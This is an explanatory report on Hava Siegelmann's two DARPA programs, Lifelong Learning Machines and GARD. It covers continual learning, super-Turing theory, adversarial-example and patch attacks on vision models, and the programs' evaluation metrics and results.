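# Lifelong Learning Machines and GARD: Hava Siegelmann's two DARPA programs on adaptive and attack-resistant AI

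## Siegelmann, DARPA and the two programs

Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) were research programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to do high-risk research for the US military. DARPA announced L2M in 2017 to develop AI systems that keep learning while in use, and GARD in 2019 to develop defenses against attempts to fool AI systems. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, created both programs while serving at DARPA from 2016 to 2020. After Siegelmann left, they had separate managers. Both programs addressed conditions that a system's designers did not foresee, and both sought ideas from biology.

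### How a DARPA program works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. In 2021 about 100 program managers oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), and most of the money went into contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. DARPA calls these contractors performers. A program manager is a specialist whom the agency hires, generally for three to five years, to conceive a program, select its teams and oversee them. Program managers have unusual freedom: they may consult outside reviewers but need not, and they can move to end a project that is going badly, though the agency's leaders must agree to start or stop one. Managers at the National Science Foundation, by contrast, mostly inherit existing programs and have to choose projects largely by a review panel's rankings.

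Once the leadership has approved an idea, DARPA announces the program and holds a "Proposers Day" to explain the technical goals to interested teams. It also publishes a broad agency announcement, which sets out the program's aims and invites proposals. Teams compete for contracts, and the winners work in one or more phases toward milestones that the manager set at the start. DARPA uses those milestones to decide whether to keep funding them. For L2M, more than thirteen months passed between the program's announcement and the naming of its teams. UMass Amherst reported that Siegelmann insisted that the teams she had picked for L2M collaborate with one another, which was not the usual practice at DARPA.

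The limited term matters for the history of both programs. DARPA programs last three to five years on average, so a manager who launches one mid-term will probably leave before it ends. DARPA prints each manager's end date on their ID badge, and DARPA (2016) counted the turnover as a strength, because a newcomer with no loyalty to a program's ideas or performers feels free to change or cut it.

### Surprise and deception

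Engineers train an ordinary neural network by showing it many examples while a training procedure adjusts the numerical weights on its connections. Once the outputs are good enough, they fix the weights and put the network to use, so it no longer learns as it works. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), which announced L2M, Siegelmann objected that no programmer can anticipate every situation. To extend a system to a new kind of situation, its owners had to take it out of service and retrain it on additional data, an approach she called "just not scalable."

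The underlying problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, with no attacker involved. In slides for DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), Praveen Pilly of HRL Laboratories, an L2M performer, described a self-driving car that enters conditions unlike those of its training, misperceives the road and behaves wrongly. The car logs what led up to the unexpected event. Engineers use the log to retrain the model, retest all of its core capabilities and send out a software update. This cycle takes several weeks, and Pilly marked it "unacceptable."

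Retraining can also make a network worse at what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its skills in shared weights, and training on new examples changes those weights to reduce the error on those examples. If the old examples are absent, nothing keeps the weights near the values that the old skills depended on. A car that has just learned to handle rain at night may get worse at driving on a clear afternoon. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all the old data and retraining on everything, but then storage and computation grow with each new condition. Pilly listed reducing both among the challenges for lifelong learning, in which a system keeps learning during use across a sequence of tasks.

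GARD dealt with deliberate attacks, which, unlike rain, can be timed to do the most harm. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of GARD, described the most familiar case, in which someone had changed the look of a stop sign and software of the kind a self-driving car uses misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would have read the altered sign without difficulty. DARPA warned that in a real attack the car would accelerate past the sign, which was an inference from the misreading rather than a report of an actual accident.

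Defenses already existed in 2019, but their designers had built them against particular attacks, and they failed when researchers tried others. This resembles Siegelmann's complaint about trained networks in general. In both cases, the system worked reliably only in the situations its engineers had prepared for.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves, for instance by adding mislabeled pictures of road signs to a training set. With an ordinary network, this requires access to the training data. But a system that keeps learning in the field also trains on whatever it sees there, so anyone who can put things in front of its sensors has some chance of teaching it something false. Success at L2M's task could therefore create more work for GARD. DARPA allowed for this in the 2019 announcement, which included systems capable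 of "adapting during its lifetime" among those GARD would eventually address but did not mention L2M by name.

In a June 2020 interview with Federal News Network, Siegelmann came closest to explaining how the two programs were related. Interviewer Tom Temin asked whether the safety of autonomous military systems had been part of the lifelong learning effort. Siegelmann answered by bringing up GARD, which she called "a second program." She said a system should be strong because it learns online, and should also be strong when "people come to deceive you." She presented the programs as complementary but did not describe a joint plan.

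### Super-Turing computation

Siegelmann came to DARPA as a theorist. She had studied computer science at the Technion, the Hebrew University and Rutgers, and at Amherst she directed the Biologically Inspired Neural and Dynamical Systems Laboratory. Her best-known work concerns recurrent neural networks, in which the units feed their outputs back into one another, so that the network's state at one moment depends on its state the moment before. If $x_j$ are the activations of the $N$ units and $u_j$ the $M$ outside inputs, each unit updates by the rule

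$$x_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}b_{ij}\,u_j(t)+c_i\Big)$$

where $a_{ij}$, $b_{ij}$ and $c_i$ are the weights and $\sigma$ leaves values between 0 and 1 alone, turns anything lower into 0 and anything higher into 1.

Researchers usually measure what such a network can compute against the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. It can carry out any program that an ordinary computer can. According to the Church-Turing thesis, no device that anyone could build can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Siegelmann (1995) disputed this in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, drawing on results she had proved with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. The network has exactly the power of a Turing machine if its weights are rational numbers (fractions),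 but more if they are real numbers. She called the more powerful system super-Turing.

The extra power comes from the weights' digits. A real number can have infinitely many digits that no program could generate, so a single weight can store an endless table of answers. For example, the *n*th binary digit of a weight could be 1 if the *n*th program in a list of all computer programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Turing had shown that no program can compute all of these digits, but a network that stores them in a weight only has to read them. In polynomial time, the real-weighted networks compute the class P/poly, which contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with the help of an advice string that has polynomial length and depends only on the input's length. In exponential time, the networks can compute every yes-or-no function of binary strings.

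An obvious objection is that nobody can build a weight with infinite precision. Siegelmann replied that a computation of *q* steps needs only about the first *q* bits. This removes the need for infinite precision, but those bits must still be correct, and for the interesting problems no program can supply them. Her physical examples, such as a particle bouncing among mirrors, assume a noise-free environment and encode the needed information in the shape of a mirror. Siegelmann conjectured that such systems exist in nature, but no one has built a machine that computes beyond Turing's limit.

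Cabessa and Siegelmann later extended this theory towards machines that learn. In *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing* (2011), they proved that networks whose weights change over time are also super-Turing, even when every weight is rational. Changing weights can therefore replace the weights with infinitely many digits used before. In *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), they extended the result to networks whose connections and number of neurons also change. But they put no constraint on where the changes come from, so the schedule of changes can itself carry information that no program could produce. A learning rule running on a normal chip is a program, so a network that it updates stays within Turing's limit however long it learns.

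Siegelmann applied the idea to L2M in *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her slides for a DARPA electronics summit in July 2018. She argued that conventional programs and machine learning share the defect of being frozen once preparation is over. Turing machines "change output based on input," she wrote, whereas super-Turing machines "change program based on inputs." In her account, living things follow programs, revise them when circumstances require it, and store the revised versions for later use. Her example of the goal was a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them.

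This is a clear and persuasive case for not freezing the system, but a much looser application of the theorems, since an ordinary computer can run a program that rewrites itself, and a Turing machine can imitate that computer. L2M did not need super-Turing physics to succeed. One performer, Teledyne Scientific, reported that its lifelong learning algorithms could run in real time on an Nvidia TX2, an off-the-shelf processor. Siegelmann's theory gave the program a way of seeing the problem, in which learning during use is part of the computation itself rather than a repair that engineers make between computations.

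### Dates and changes of manager

The main events ran in this order:

- July 2016: Siegelmann joined DARPA on leave from the university, with lifelong learning already among her stated interests, according to DARPA's *Dr. Hava Siegelmann*.
- March 16, 2017: DARPA announced L2M as a four-year program.
- May 3, 2018: DARPA named the L2M teams, among them groups at the University of California, Irvine, Tufts and the University of Wyoming, in DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018).
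- July 2018: Siegelmann presented L2M as a manager in the Microsystems Technology Office, DARPA's electronics office.
- February 6, 2019: DARPA announced GARD, with Siegelmann now in the Information Innovation Office, which handled software and cybersecurity.
- Mid-2020: Siegelmann returned to Amherst.
- October 20, 2021: Ted Senator opened a workshop as program manager of L2M, by then in its second phase.
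- December 21, 2021: Bruce Draper spoke for GARD as its program manager in a release by DARPA (2021) about the program's testing tools.

The best estimate for Siegelmann's departure from DARPA is late June or July 2020. Temin spoke of three years at the agency, but UMass Amherst's *Hava Siegelmann* gives a four-year term, which fits a start in July 2016 and an end around the middle of 2020. The June 2020 press release that became IndraStra's *DARPA Awards Meritorious Public Service Medal to Professor Hava Siegelmann* (2020) still described her as "on loan" to the agency, but at the end of that month Temin introduced her as back in her professorship.

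Senator joined DARPA's Defense Sciences Office in August 2018, according to DARPA's *Mr. Ted Senator*. He also led SAIL-ON, a program on AI systems that face novel situations, so L2M went to someone already working on a related problem. Draper, a computer vision researcher, managed programs in the Information Innovation Office from 2019 to 2023. His CV (Draper, 2025) lists GARD among the programs he "inherited and managed" rather than those he created. Siegelmann ran L2M for more than three years and GARD for less than a year and a half after their announcements. She deserves the credit for conceiving GARD, but Draper was managing it when its testing tools were released to the public.

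DARPA honored Siegelmann for both programs in June 2020 with the Meritorious Public Service Medal, which UMass Amherst described as the third-highest honor the Department of the Army can give a private citizen (Temin called it the Defense Department's highest civilian honor). The university quoted the citation as saying that "She created and managed some of DARPA's largest and most advanced AI programs," with L2M as the leading example. The citation also credited her with GARD, described as a program to establish the theoretical vulnerabilities of machine learning systems and encourage effective defenses. DARPA also praised her other work, including a system that doses insulin and dextrose for patients and a method for groups to learn from shared data without revealing it. L2M and GARD therefore appear together as parts of one manager's record, alongside several projects not closely related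 to them.

Siegelmann predicted at the time that in five years AI systems would mainly be "of the L2M variety" or contain L2M components. That has not come true in the sense she meant, because the large language models that dominated AI in 2025 still ran on weights that their makers had fixed before release.

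## What the founding documents asked for

### L2M's five capabilities

DARPA invited proposals for L2M on April 12, 2017, according to Mishory's *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (2017). Its reasons were partly military. FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like ‘biological systems’* reported that the agency wanted AI for supply chains, logistics and visual recognition. Taking a system offline to reprogram it could disrupt a mission.

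In her July 2018 slides, Siegelmann divided the goal into five core capabilities. One of them, continual learning, means learning during use, from data that are "not i.i.d." Ordinary training assumes independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, in which every example comes from the same source and none depends on the one before. But a car's camera might record an hour of dry highway and then an hour of fog, and training on the frames in that order would risk catastrophic forgetting.

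Adaptation to new tasks and circumstances means applying old skills to new situations without losing them. For example, what a car learns from driving on snow should help it drive on ice. A system could avoid forgetting by keeping each skill in a separate network, but it would then have to learn every new task from scratch.

Goal-driven perception means choosing what to attend to based on the mission. *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022) described how HRL Laboratories modeled this on two chemical systems in the brain. The acetylcholine system tracked the uncertainty that normally comes with a task, and the noradrenaline system tracked unusual uncertainty, which signaled that the task had changed. HRL's network detected a change of task in fewer than ten samples and identified the new task within 20 to 30.

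Selective plasticity means controlling which parts of a network can change, and when. If every weight moves freely, the network forgets, and if none moves, it cannot learn. Elastic Weight Consolidation, an earlier method that HRL used for comparison, deals with this by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

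Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Important weights stay close to their old values, while unimportant ones can change a lot. HRL's own method, Sliced Cramer Preservation, used the distribution of a layer's outputs over many examples to determine what to protect.

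Safety and monitoring, last on Siegelmann's list, means ensuring correct behavior in a system that continues to change.

### Limits on a system that changes itself

When DARPA launched L2M, it wanted systems that would learn within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override." It also asked for ways to monitor a system's behavior, restrict how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary.

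It is harder to guarantee that a lifelong learner will stay within set limits than an ordinary network. Engineers can test an ordinary network before release, and the results stay valid because its weights stay the same. A lifelong learner's weights change with each update, so earlier test results may no longer apply. If a limit exists only in the learned weights, the system could also forget it, as it could any other skill. The limit therefore has to be stored where learning cannot change it, or something outside the learner has to enforce it.

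HRL tried both approaches. Before deployment, it trained a separate "instinct" network to steer an agent away from hazards while the agent learned a new task. It also built a reflex module that watched for danger, took over from the normal controller and ran a short sequence of actions to return the system to a safer state. The module recognized danger by the uncertainty in the system's own predictions. That seems reasonable for an unexpected obstacle but less so for a deliberate deception, because a deceived network can be confident in a wrong answer and the reflex might never activate. Communications of the ACM described how Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google added imperceptible patterns to a picture of a school bus until a network confidently labeled it an ostrich.

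DARPA's later wording was softer. In May 2018 it wrote of "innate system limits." In DARPA (2019), published five weeks after GARD's launch, Siegelmann said L2M systems should be "subject to safety limits." She still counted these limits as part of L2M's prime objective, so the safety work had not moved to GARD.

### Complete systems and biological mechanisms

DARPA split L2M into two technical areas. Teams in the first were to build complete learning systems and their components, and demonstrate them in software or in a physical machine. According to Siegelmann's slides, these teams were also to do theoretical work, including on how to combine learning from labeled examples, unlabeled data and rewards.

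Teams in the second area were to study how living things learn and turn the mechanisms into algorithms. According to FedScoop, DARPA invited work not only on the human brain but also on simpler animals and organisms with no brain, because these are less complex and still behave in remarkable ways. The University of California, Irvine team studied how the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the cortex, which learns slowly, share the work. Tufts researchers studied how salamanders regenerate, hoping to build robots that could alter their own structure after an injury. The University of Wyoming group based its work on memory reconsolidation, the process by which a brain revises a memory after recalling it. The group wanted a system that would use context to select stored memories and recombine them for a new situation.

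Hod Lipson's team at Columbia worked without a biological model, training a neural network to reproduce its own weights. This is difficult because training changes the weights the network has to reproduce. Lipson's longer-term aim was a system that could use knowledge of its own structure to improve itself.

### GARD's three objectives

DARPA published GARD's broad agency announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), on February 12, 2019, six days after the launch. The agency described an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers kept finding attacks that bypassed each new defense, and recent theory suggested that attacks on deep networks might be inevitable.

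DARPA thought one existing defense promising. In adversarial training, engineers train a network on the most damaging inputs they can find:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that causes the largest error, within a size limit $\varepsilon$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. Ideally, this protects against any attack within the limit, however the attacker finds the change. But training is slow, and the protection depends on how the engineers measure the size of a change. A network that tolerates slight changes to every pixel may still fail when a sticker changes a few pixels completely.

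GARD therefore had three objectives:

- a theory of what makes machine learning defensible, with performance bounds that depend on the threat and the available resources
- general defenses that work against broad classes of attack
- a framework for testing defenses in realistic scenarios, to find out which works best in a given situation

The program covered attacks that poison training data as well as attacks on finished systems. It also covered attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and all its weights. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a blind attack, they have no access to the network, so they design the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari told Communications of the ACM that such attacks often transfer because different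 networks tend to learn the same correlations from the data.

DARPA stressed blind attacks because hiding the model does not protect against them. It also stressed physical attacks, such as stickers on a street sign, because protecting the digital image from tampering does not help when the camera accurately photographs an altered sign.

### Three phases and separate testers

GARD was to last 48 months, in three phases. In the first phase, of 12 months, teams would defend systems with a single sensor, such as one camera. The second phase, of 18 months, would add systems with several cameras or microphones, and combinations of attacks. In the third phase, also of 18 months, teams would defend systems that mix different kinds of sensor, such as video with audio, using defenses that gather extra data or adapt to an attack. The attackers in the tests would also get stronger, with black-box attacks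 in the second phase and white-box attacks in the third.

Extra sensors can help a defender because the system can check their readings against one another. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not change the shape that a depth sensor measures. But extra sensors also give an attacker more inputs to target, and DARPA expected that someone might eventually attack several at once.

Every team building defenses had to work on still images, plus audio, video or both. DARPA wanted image collections at least as large as ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, because much earlier work had used data too simple to test a large system. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world.

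DARPA kept the teams that built defenses apart from the team that built the testbed. An organization could bid for both jobs, but if it won a contract for theory or defenses, it could have no part in the testbed. DARPA said this was to avoid conflicts of interest and keep the results objective. The testbed team also had to implement the baselines, the existing defenses that GARD would compare new ones against, so a team with both jobs could have made its own defense look good by implementing the baselines badly. A separate government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests, scoring defenses mainly on how much accuracy they restored under attack.

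Another rule weakened the tests by limiting teams to published attacks and putting the development of new ones out of scope. The testbed team would add attacks as researchers published them, but a real opponent has no reason to publish. DARPA had criticized earlier defenses for failing against attacks their designers had not considered, and tests built on known attacks cannot rule out the same fault in a new defense.

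### Why GARD excluded ordinary noise

GARD also excluded data theft, conventional cybersecurity, attacks on military systems and methods that only detect attacks. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise, meaning random disturbances such as grain in a photograph, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

Robustness to random noise depends on how often a random $\delta$ makes the system fail, $\Pr[f(x+\delta)\neq y]$, while robustness to an attack depends on whether any permitted $\delta$ can make it fail, even a rare one.

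A simple classifier shows how much more an attack can do than random noise. Suppose it multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results and chooses a label based on whether the total is above zero. If noise moves every value up or down at random by a small amount $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each change so that they all push the total in the same direction, which moves it by $\varepsilon n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the attack moves the total nearly 390 times as far as typical noise does. The probability that noise would exactly match the attacker's pattern is $2^{-n}$, so engineers could test this classifier on random noise for years without seeing the failure.

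Elsewhere in the same document, DARPA did address natural disturbances, writing that GARD should make systems robust to the perturbations they meet in real operation. It described game theory and AI strategy as more appropriate to other programs, but it did not cite L2M's work on changing conditions, or any other program, as a reason for excluding noise.

### What the programs had in common

The clearest similarity between L2M and GARD is their criticism of systems that cannot adapt. Siegelmann warned in her L2M slides that frozen AI "malfunctions in circumstances that exceed preparation." In GARD's broad agency announcement, DARPA complained that "current defense methods are fixed" and argued that a defense able to adapt to variations in an attack would be considerably more robust. Both programs thus proposed adaptation as the remedy, L2M for failures in unfamiliar circumstances and GARD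 for vulnerability to attacks. DARPA also refused to fund merely incremental research in both programs, but it does so in many others, so this is weak evidence of a connection.

Both programs also looked to biology. At GARD's launch, Siegelmann compared the defenses she wanted to the immune system, which "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack" so that it responds better next time. This also fairly describes lifelong learning, since the body meets something new, changes itself and keeps what it has learned. DARPA's other examples were sensory perception and the contest between bacteria and viruses. It was interested in how several biological mechanisms work together to make an organism robust.

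Biology had a much smaller role in GARD than in L2M. DARPA warned that "biological fidelity is not by itself evidence for adversarial robustness" and said it would judge every approach by how well it defended AI systems. Understanding living things better was not a goal of the program. In L2M, a team could win a contract to study an organism's learning mechanisms, though DARPA expected the work to produce algorithms.

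The most direct link between the programs would have been a plan to defend the kind of system that L2M was building. DARPA said at GARD's launch that it wanted to cover such systems, but it did not require this in the broad agency announcement six days later, where the terms "L2M" and "lifelong learning" do not appear. The only adaptive elements DARPA required were defenses and sensors. Teams could choose to study systems that learn from rewards, make decisions in real time or act with substantial autonomy, which was the option closest to L2M.

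There are a few signs of interest in security on L2M's side. In her slides, Siegelmann called for hardware that "supports updates, protects manipulations," probably meaning protection against tampering. In 2017, DARPA spokesman Jared Adams told FedScoop that L2M was relevant in theme to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest for computers that find and patch security flaws without human help. Neither was a plan for a joint program. Osborn (2019), who interviewed Siegelmann about both programs a month after GARD's launch, called GARD "related, yet distinct," which fits the documents well.

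### Where their aims differed

| | L2M | GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of failure | New tasks and changing conditions | An opponent who manipulates inputs |
| Main product | Systems that learn during use | Defenses, with theory and a testbed |
| Safety | One capability among five | The whole aim |
| Biology | One of two technical areas | An optional source of ideas |

The most important distinction is between a changing world and an opponent. "If you learn all the time, you will not have as many surprises," Siegelmann told Osborn. This is true of snow, which does not change in response to what a car learns. An opponent, however, can study the improved car and look for whatever still fools it. They can also try to teach it something false, which researchers later tested in experiments.

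Safety had a different meaning in L2M than in GARD, which was concerned with intentional harm. DARPA's *L2M*, the program's web page, describes ordinary AI as subject to safety hazards in any situation outside its programming and training. In her 2020 interview with Federal News Network, Siegelmann went further and said that L2M was meant to solve "really the safety issue that we have with AI today." On that view, all five capabilities serve safety, because a car that can handle an unfamiliar road is less likely to crash. The fifth capability deals with a risk that L2M itself creates, that a system will learn to behave badly.

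The programs also differed in how much of existing machine learning they would replace. L2M sought new learning mechanisms from the start. In GARD, DARPA mostly asked for ways to protect the kinds of model already in use, and it named adversarial training as a possible baseline. Siegelmann's own view of GARD was closer to L2M's aim. She told Osborn that GARD might succeed "by either defending the current one or making new machine learning."

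Siegelmann later told Communications of the ACM that the weakness was intrinsic to deep learning, because engineers train all deep networks in essentially the same way, by passing the errors in their outputs back through the layers. She said she would have no qualms about giving up deep learning where security matters, and suggested systems that choose their own questions instead of accepting whatever examples people give them. Draper, who was running GARD by then, thought there might be "no silver bullet" and wanted at least to make AI systems very difficult to fool.

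## What controlled tests found

L2M's evaluators tested whether a system kept its old skills while it learned new ones, while GARD's measured how much accuracy a defense restored under attack.

### How evaluators measured lifelong learning

Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, evaluated five L2M systems, each in its own simulated world. One drove cars and motorcycles, one identified objects from a drone, one searched homes for furniture, one explored open terrain and one played parts of the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluation team, led from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, did not try to rank the systems because their worlds were too different.

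Each run, called a lifetime, alternated between two kinds of block. In a learning block, the system practiced one task. In an evaluation block, the evaluators froze its weights and tested it on every task. If $E_n(t)$ is the score on task $t$ after learning block $n$, the five measures are:

- Performance maintenance is the average of $E_n(t)-E_m(t)$, where $m$ is the block in which the system last practiced $t$ and $n$ is a later block spent on something else. A negative value means forgetting.
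- Forward transfer is $E_n(t)/E_{n-1}(t)$ for a task the system has not yet practiced, so it measures how much learning one task helps with the next.
- Backward transfer is the same ratio for a task the system has already practiced.
- Relative performance is the system's total score while learning a task, divided by the total for a "single-task expert" that practiced only that task.
- Sample efficiency is $\frac{V_L}{V_S}\cdot\frac{T_S}{T_L}$, where $V$ is the best score reached and $T$ the amount of practice needed to reach it, for the lifelong learner ($L$) and the single-task expert ($S$). A learner that reaches the expert's best score in half the practice gets 2.

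A system demonstrates lifelong learning on performance maintenance if it scores above 0, and on any other measure if it scores above 1. The standard is strict because a system that forgets even slightly falls short.

HRL Laboratories tested its system in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three tasks: driving a car, riding a motorcycle, and riding a motorcycle in the opposite lane. The motorcycle handled differently from the car, and its camera pointed 45 degrees to one side. The system earned rewards for moving toward its destination in the right lane and lost them for collisions. In some lifetimes it practiced each version of a task in one long block, and in others HRL divided the practice into shorter blocks and shuffled them.

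| Measure | Threshold | Long blocks (33 lifetimes) | Short, shuffled blocks (30 lifetimes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 0 | −0.24 | −2.21 |
| Forward transfer | 1 | 10.02 | 10.71 |
| Backward transfer | 1 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Relative performance | 1 | 2.49 | 1.85 |
| Sample efficiency | 1 | 10.02 | 6.25 |

The system passed every measure except performance maintenance, where the average loss was small but varied a lot between lifetimes. Its forward transfer scores mean that learning one task made it about ten times better at another task it had not yet practiced. That is less impressive if the starting score was close to zero, and Baker and colleagues found that very small starting scores made these ratios unstable.

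The evaluators tested 18 configurations across the five teams, including early versions and some with parts removed. They counted 52 of 90 scores as meeting the threshold, though the caption of their results table gives 45 of 85. Forward transfer, which measures how much earlier learning helps with new tasks, met the threshold in 13 configurations, while performance maintenance, which measures how well a system retains old tasks, met it in only 3.

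The evaluators also tried to measure how quickly a system recovered a skill after its performance dropped. They abandoned this measure, partly because some systems never got back to their earlier level.

### Trade-offs, and what "robust" meant

Researchers usually expect a trade-off between stability (how well a system keeps what it knows) and plasticity (how easily it learns something new). Teledyne's drone system showed this trade-off when tested with and without a component for consolidating memories. With the component, it scored higher for forward transfer (11.69 versus 10.47) but lower for performance maintenance (0.56 versus 1.68).

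HRL repeated 15 of the shuffled lifetimes with the protection for old skills reduced to a tenth of its normal strength. Performance maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26 and relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. The improvement in performance maintenance was only borderline significant (p = 0.055); the other two changes were clearer. HRL had predicted that weaker protection would help. A short block can end before the system has learned its task well, so strong protection preserves a poor version of the skill and interferes when the task comes back.

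Baker and colleagues proposed another trade-off, between sample efficiency and robust learning. They measured robustness by performance maintenance, so a "robust" system was one that kept its skills as its tasks changed. Nobody tried to fool the systems in these case studies, so a system could get an excellent score and still mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign.

The main evidence for this trade-off came from a household robot system led by the University of Pennsylvania. Between the evaluations at months 15 and 18, its performance maintenance improved from −14.0 to 4.4 while its sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. But the standard deviation of the earlier efficiency score was 1.96, larger than the score. A comparison of two of the team's image classifiers is more convincing. The faster learner scored 3.40 for sample efficiency and −20.81 for performance maintenance,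 while the slower one scored 1.61 and −0.44. Across all the teams' results, the correlation between the two measures was weak, at −0.25.

Teledyne's final report on its L2M work, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), also described experiments with noisy images. These tested robustness to random noise, which GARD had excluded.

### GARD's two scores

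In GARD's broad agency announcement, DARPA based its main scores on four measurements of accuracy:

- $N$, with no attack and no defense
- $P$, under attack with no defense
- $B$, under attack with the baseline defense
- $M$, under attack with the new defense

The defense figure of merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. The other score, improvement over baseline, compares the accuracy it restores with the accuracy the baseline restores:

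$$\text{figure of merit}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{improvement over baseline}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DARPA set targets for both scores in each phase:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline defense raises its accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new defense raises it to 74%. The new defense's figure of merit is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80, and its improvement over baseline is 0.64/0.30 = 2.13. These scores beat both phase 2 targets for images but miss both phase 3 targets.

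The two scores are closely related. Dividing the top and bottom of the second by $N-P$ gives

$$\frac{M-P}{B-P}=\frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)}$$

which is the new defense's figure of merit divided by the baseline's. In the example, that is 0.80/0.375, or 2.13 again.

This makes some targets impossible to reach when the baseline is good. If $M$ cannot exceed $N$, a perfect defense in the example would score 0.80/0.30 = 2.67, below the phase 3 target of 3. A defense can reach 3 only if the baseline restores no more than a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, a defense can reach the target of 100 only if the baseline restores no more than 1%, so DARPA apparently expected the baselines there to be almost useless.

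DARPA's rule for handling variation was also unclear. The targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of scores from random samples of inputs, which could mean that nine in ten samples had to reach the target or that only one in ten had to.

### Baseline defenses on the Armory testbed

GARD researchers built Armory, a software testbed that runs a chosen attack against a model, with or without a defense, and records the results. Its published baseline results provide real values for $N$, $P$ and $B$.

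Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* used images from the same driving simulator as HRL's L2M tests. The detectors had to find and label objects. Their score, mean average precision, can range from 0 to 1. The table gives results for two published patch attacks, Adversarial Patch and Robust DPatch, on street-level test sets of 20 images. The last two columns are calculated from these results using GARD's formulas.

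| Sensors and attack | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | Baseline's figure of merit | Improvement score of a perfect defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| Camera and depth, Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Camera only, Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 | −0.9 |

Against Robust DPatch with both sensors, the baseline worked so well that even a perfect defense would have missed the phase 1 target of 1.3. With only a camera, the baseline, JPEG compression, made the detector perform worse than it did with no defense. This made the improvement score meaningless, because a perfect defense would get a negative score.

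Adding a depth sensor raised the detector's scores but did not stop the Adversarial Patch attack, which could also change the depth readings by up to three meters. The attack lowered the score by 0.41 with a camera alone and by 0.40 with both sensors.

Baseline defenses also did badly in other tests. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)*, which used overhead images, the defense lowered the detector's score in four of six attack settings. It also lowered the score on unaltered images from 0.284 to 0.232. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one patch attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the baseline defense.

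No public document appears to report how GARD's new defenses scored against DARPA's targets, so it is unclear whether any team met those targets. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech released the code for the defenses they submitted, so outsiders can test them.

### Printed patches in real scenes

A patch that works in a digital image may fail once printed, because distance, angle and light change how it looks to a camera. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested this at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. They designed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three object detectors detect an object that was not there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 pictures of the printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. This was before GARD's planned start that December, but DARPA later included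 the dataset among the program's resources.

The researchers compared these photographs with ordinary pictures to which they had digitally added the patches. The table shows how often each detector falsely detected an object in images containing patches designed for that detector.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed |
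|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
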